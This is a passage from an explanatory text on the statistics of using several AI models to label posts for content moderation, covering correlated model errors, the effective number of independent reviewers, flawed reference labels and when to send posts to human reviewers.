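A platform might try to avoid the human sample by applying the Dawid–Skene model to labels from several AI models, but copies of the same model won't work. When Mamaev and colleagues reran two models on a second computer platform, over 98% of the labels stayed the same. The Dawid–Skene model would count that consistency as accuracy, as it did with reviewers E and F.

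Different models also make many of the same mistakes. A standard formula from survey research converts the average correlation $\rho$ between the errors of $k$ reviewers into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. The models judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar models could raise that to at most 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas less than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Combining their labels with the Dawid–Skene model gave the right answer 70.7% of the time, compared with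 72.0% for a simple majority vote and 71.8% for the best single model.

Using models from several developers may not make the reviewers much more independent. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 between models from different developers and about 0.44 between models from the same developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found a substantially higher correlation between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models.

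Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 300 pairs from a safety dataset. The models' errors correlated at 0.60, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent models. They were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. A panel that added three Gemini models and five small open models was right 71.3% of the time, although the small models averaged only 65% by themselves. Weaker reviewers can be useful if they make different mistakes. On another benchmark, however, the three strong models did better without the others (93.3% against 91.5%).

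Correlations like these may overstate how many mistakes the models share. The studies count any disagreement with the reference label as an error, so when that label is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. If three models each erred independently on 4% of items, and the reference labels were wrong on 4%, each model would appear to be 92% accurate and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.46. On the other benchmark, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 scored 91–93%, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the reference labels barely changed their result, but they report this check for ten weaker judgements, from models that made many more errors of their own.

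Kohli's data suggest that much of the correlation is real. On pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and the reference label is presumably sound, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent models. But those pairs concern the logic of sentences, and nobody can collect equally sound reference labels for posts on which people's values differ.

### Errors in the human sample

A correction moves the AI total towards the total that the human reviewers would have given. Reviewer B from the error-rate example, who had a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.99, would flag about 4% of posts when 5% break the rules. If B labels the human sample, the corrected AI estimate will be close to 4% too. Having B label more posts would narrow the interval around that wrong number. Lee and colleagues state that they treat human judgement as the truth and assume that people have already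 resolved any disagreement.

People and models can also make the same error because of a flaw in the guideline. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) simulates a project that excludes violent events from its definition of a protest but omits that exclusion from its guideline. The 1,000 human labels follow the incomplete guideline perfectly, and the 10,000 AI labels follow it with some random error. Comparing the two sets would reveal the random error but not the missing exclusion, because both sets count violent events as protests.

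*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that published reference labels may depend on conventions that human reviewers know but nobody wrote down, while a model has to rely on the written policy. The correction would then treat the model's faithful reading of the policy as an error. Adding the convention to the prompt would be better than applying the correction, and it would also tell users what the rule is.

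Nakamura and colleagues argue that a project shouldn't automatically side with the human when a person and a model disagree. In their tests, recent models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and models disagreed most on the texts that divided people. They propose sending people the texts on which models disagree, so that people can improve the guideline. But models can agree with people this often and still share a bias, such as the low threshold that Sachdeva and Boudol found in all nine models.

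Disagreement between models helps identify wrong labels, but models can also agree on a wrong label. In Kohli's test, the majority label was right 63% of the time when the models disagreed and 91% when they were unanimous. A platform that sent only disputed posts to human reviewers would miss the 9% of unanimous labels that were wrong. It should therefore also send them a random sample of posts on which the models agree, and include reviewers who are likely to recognise what the models and the usual reviewers miss.
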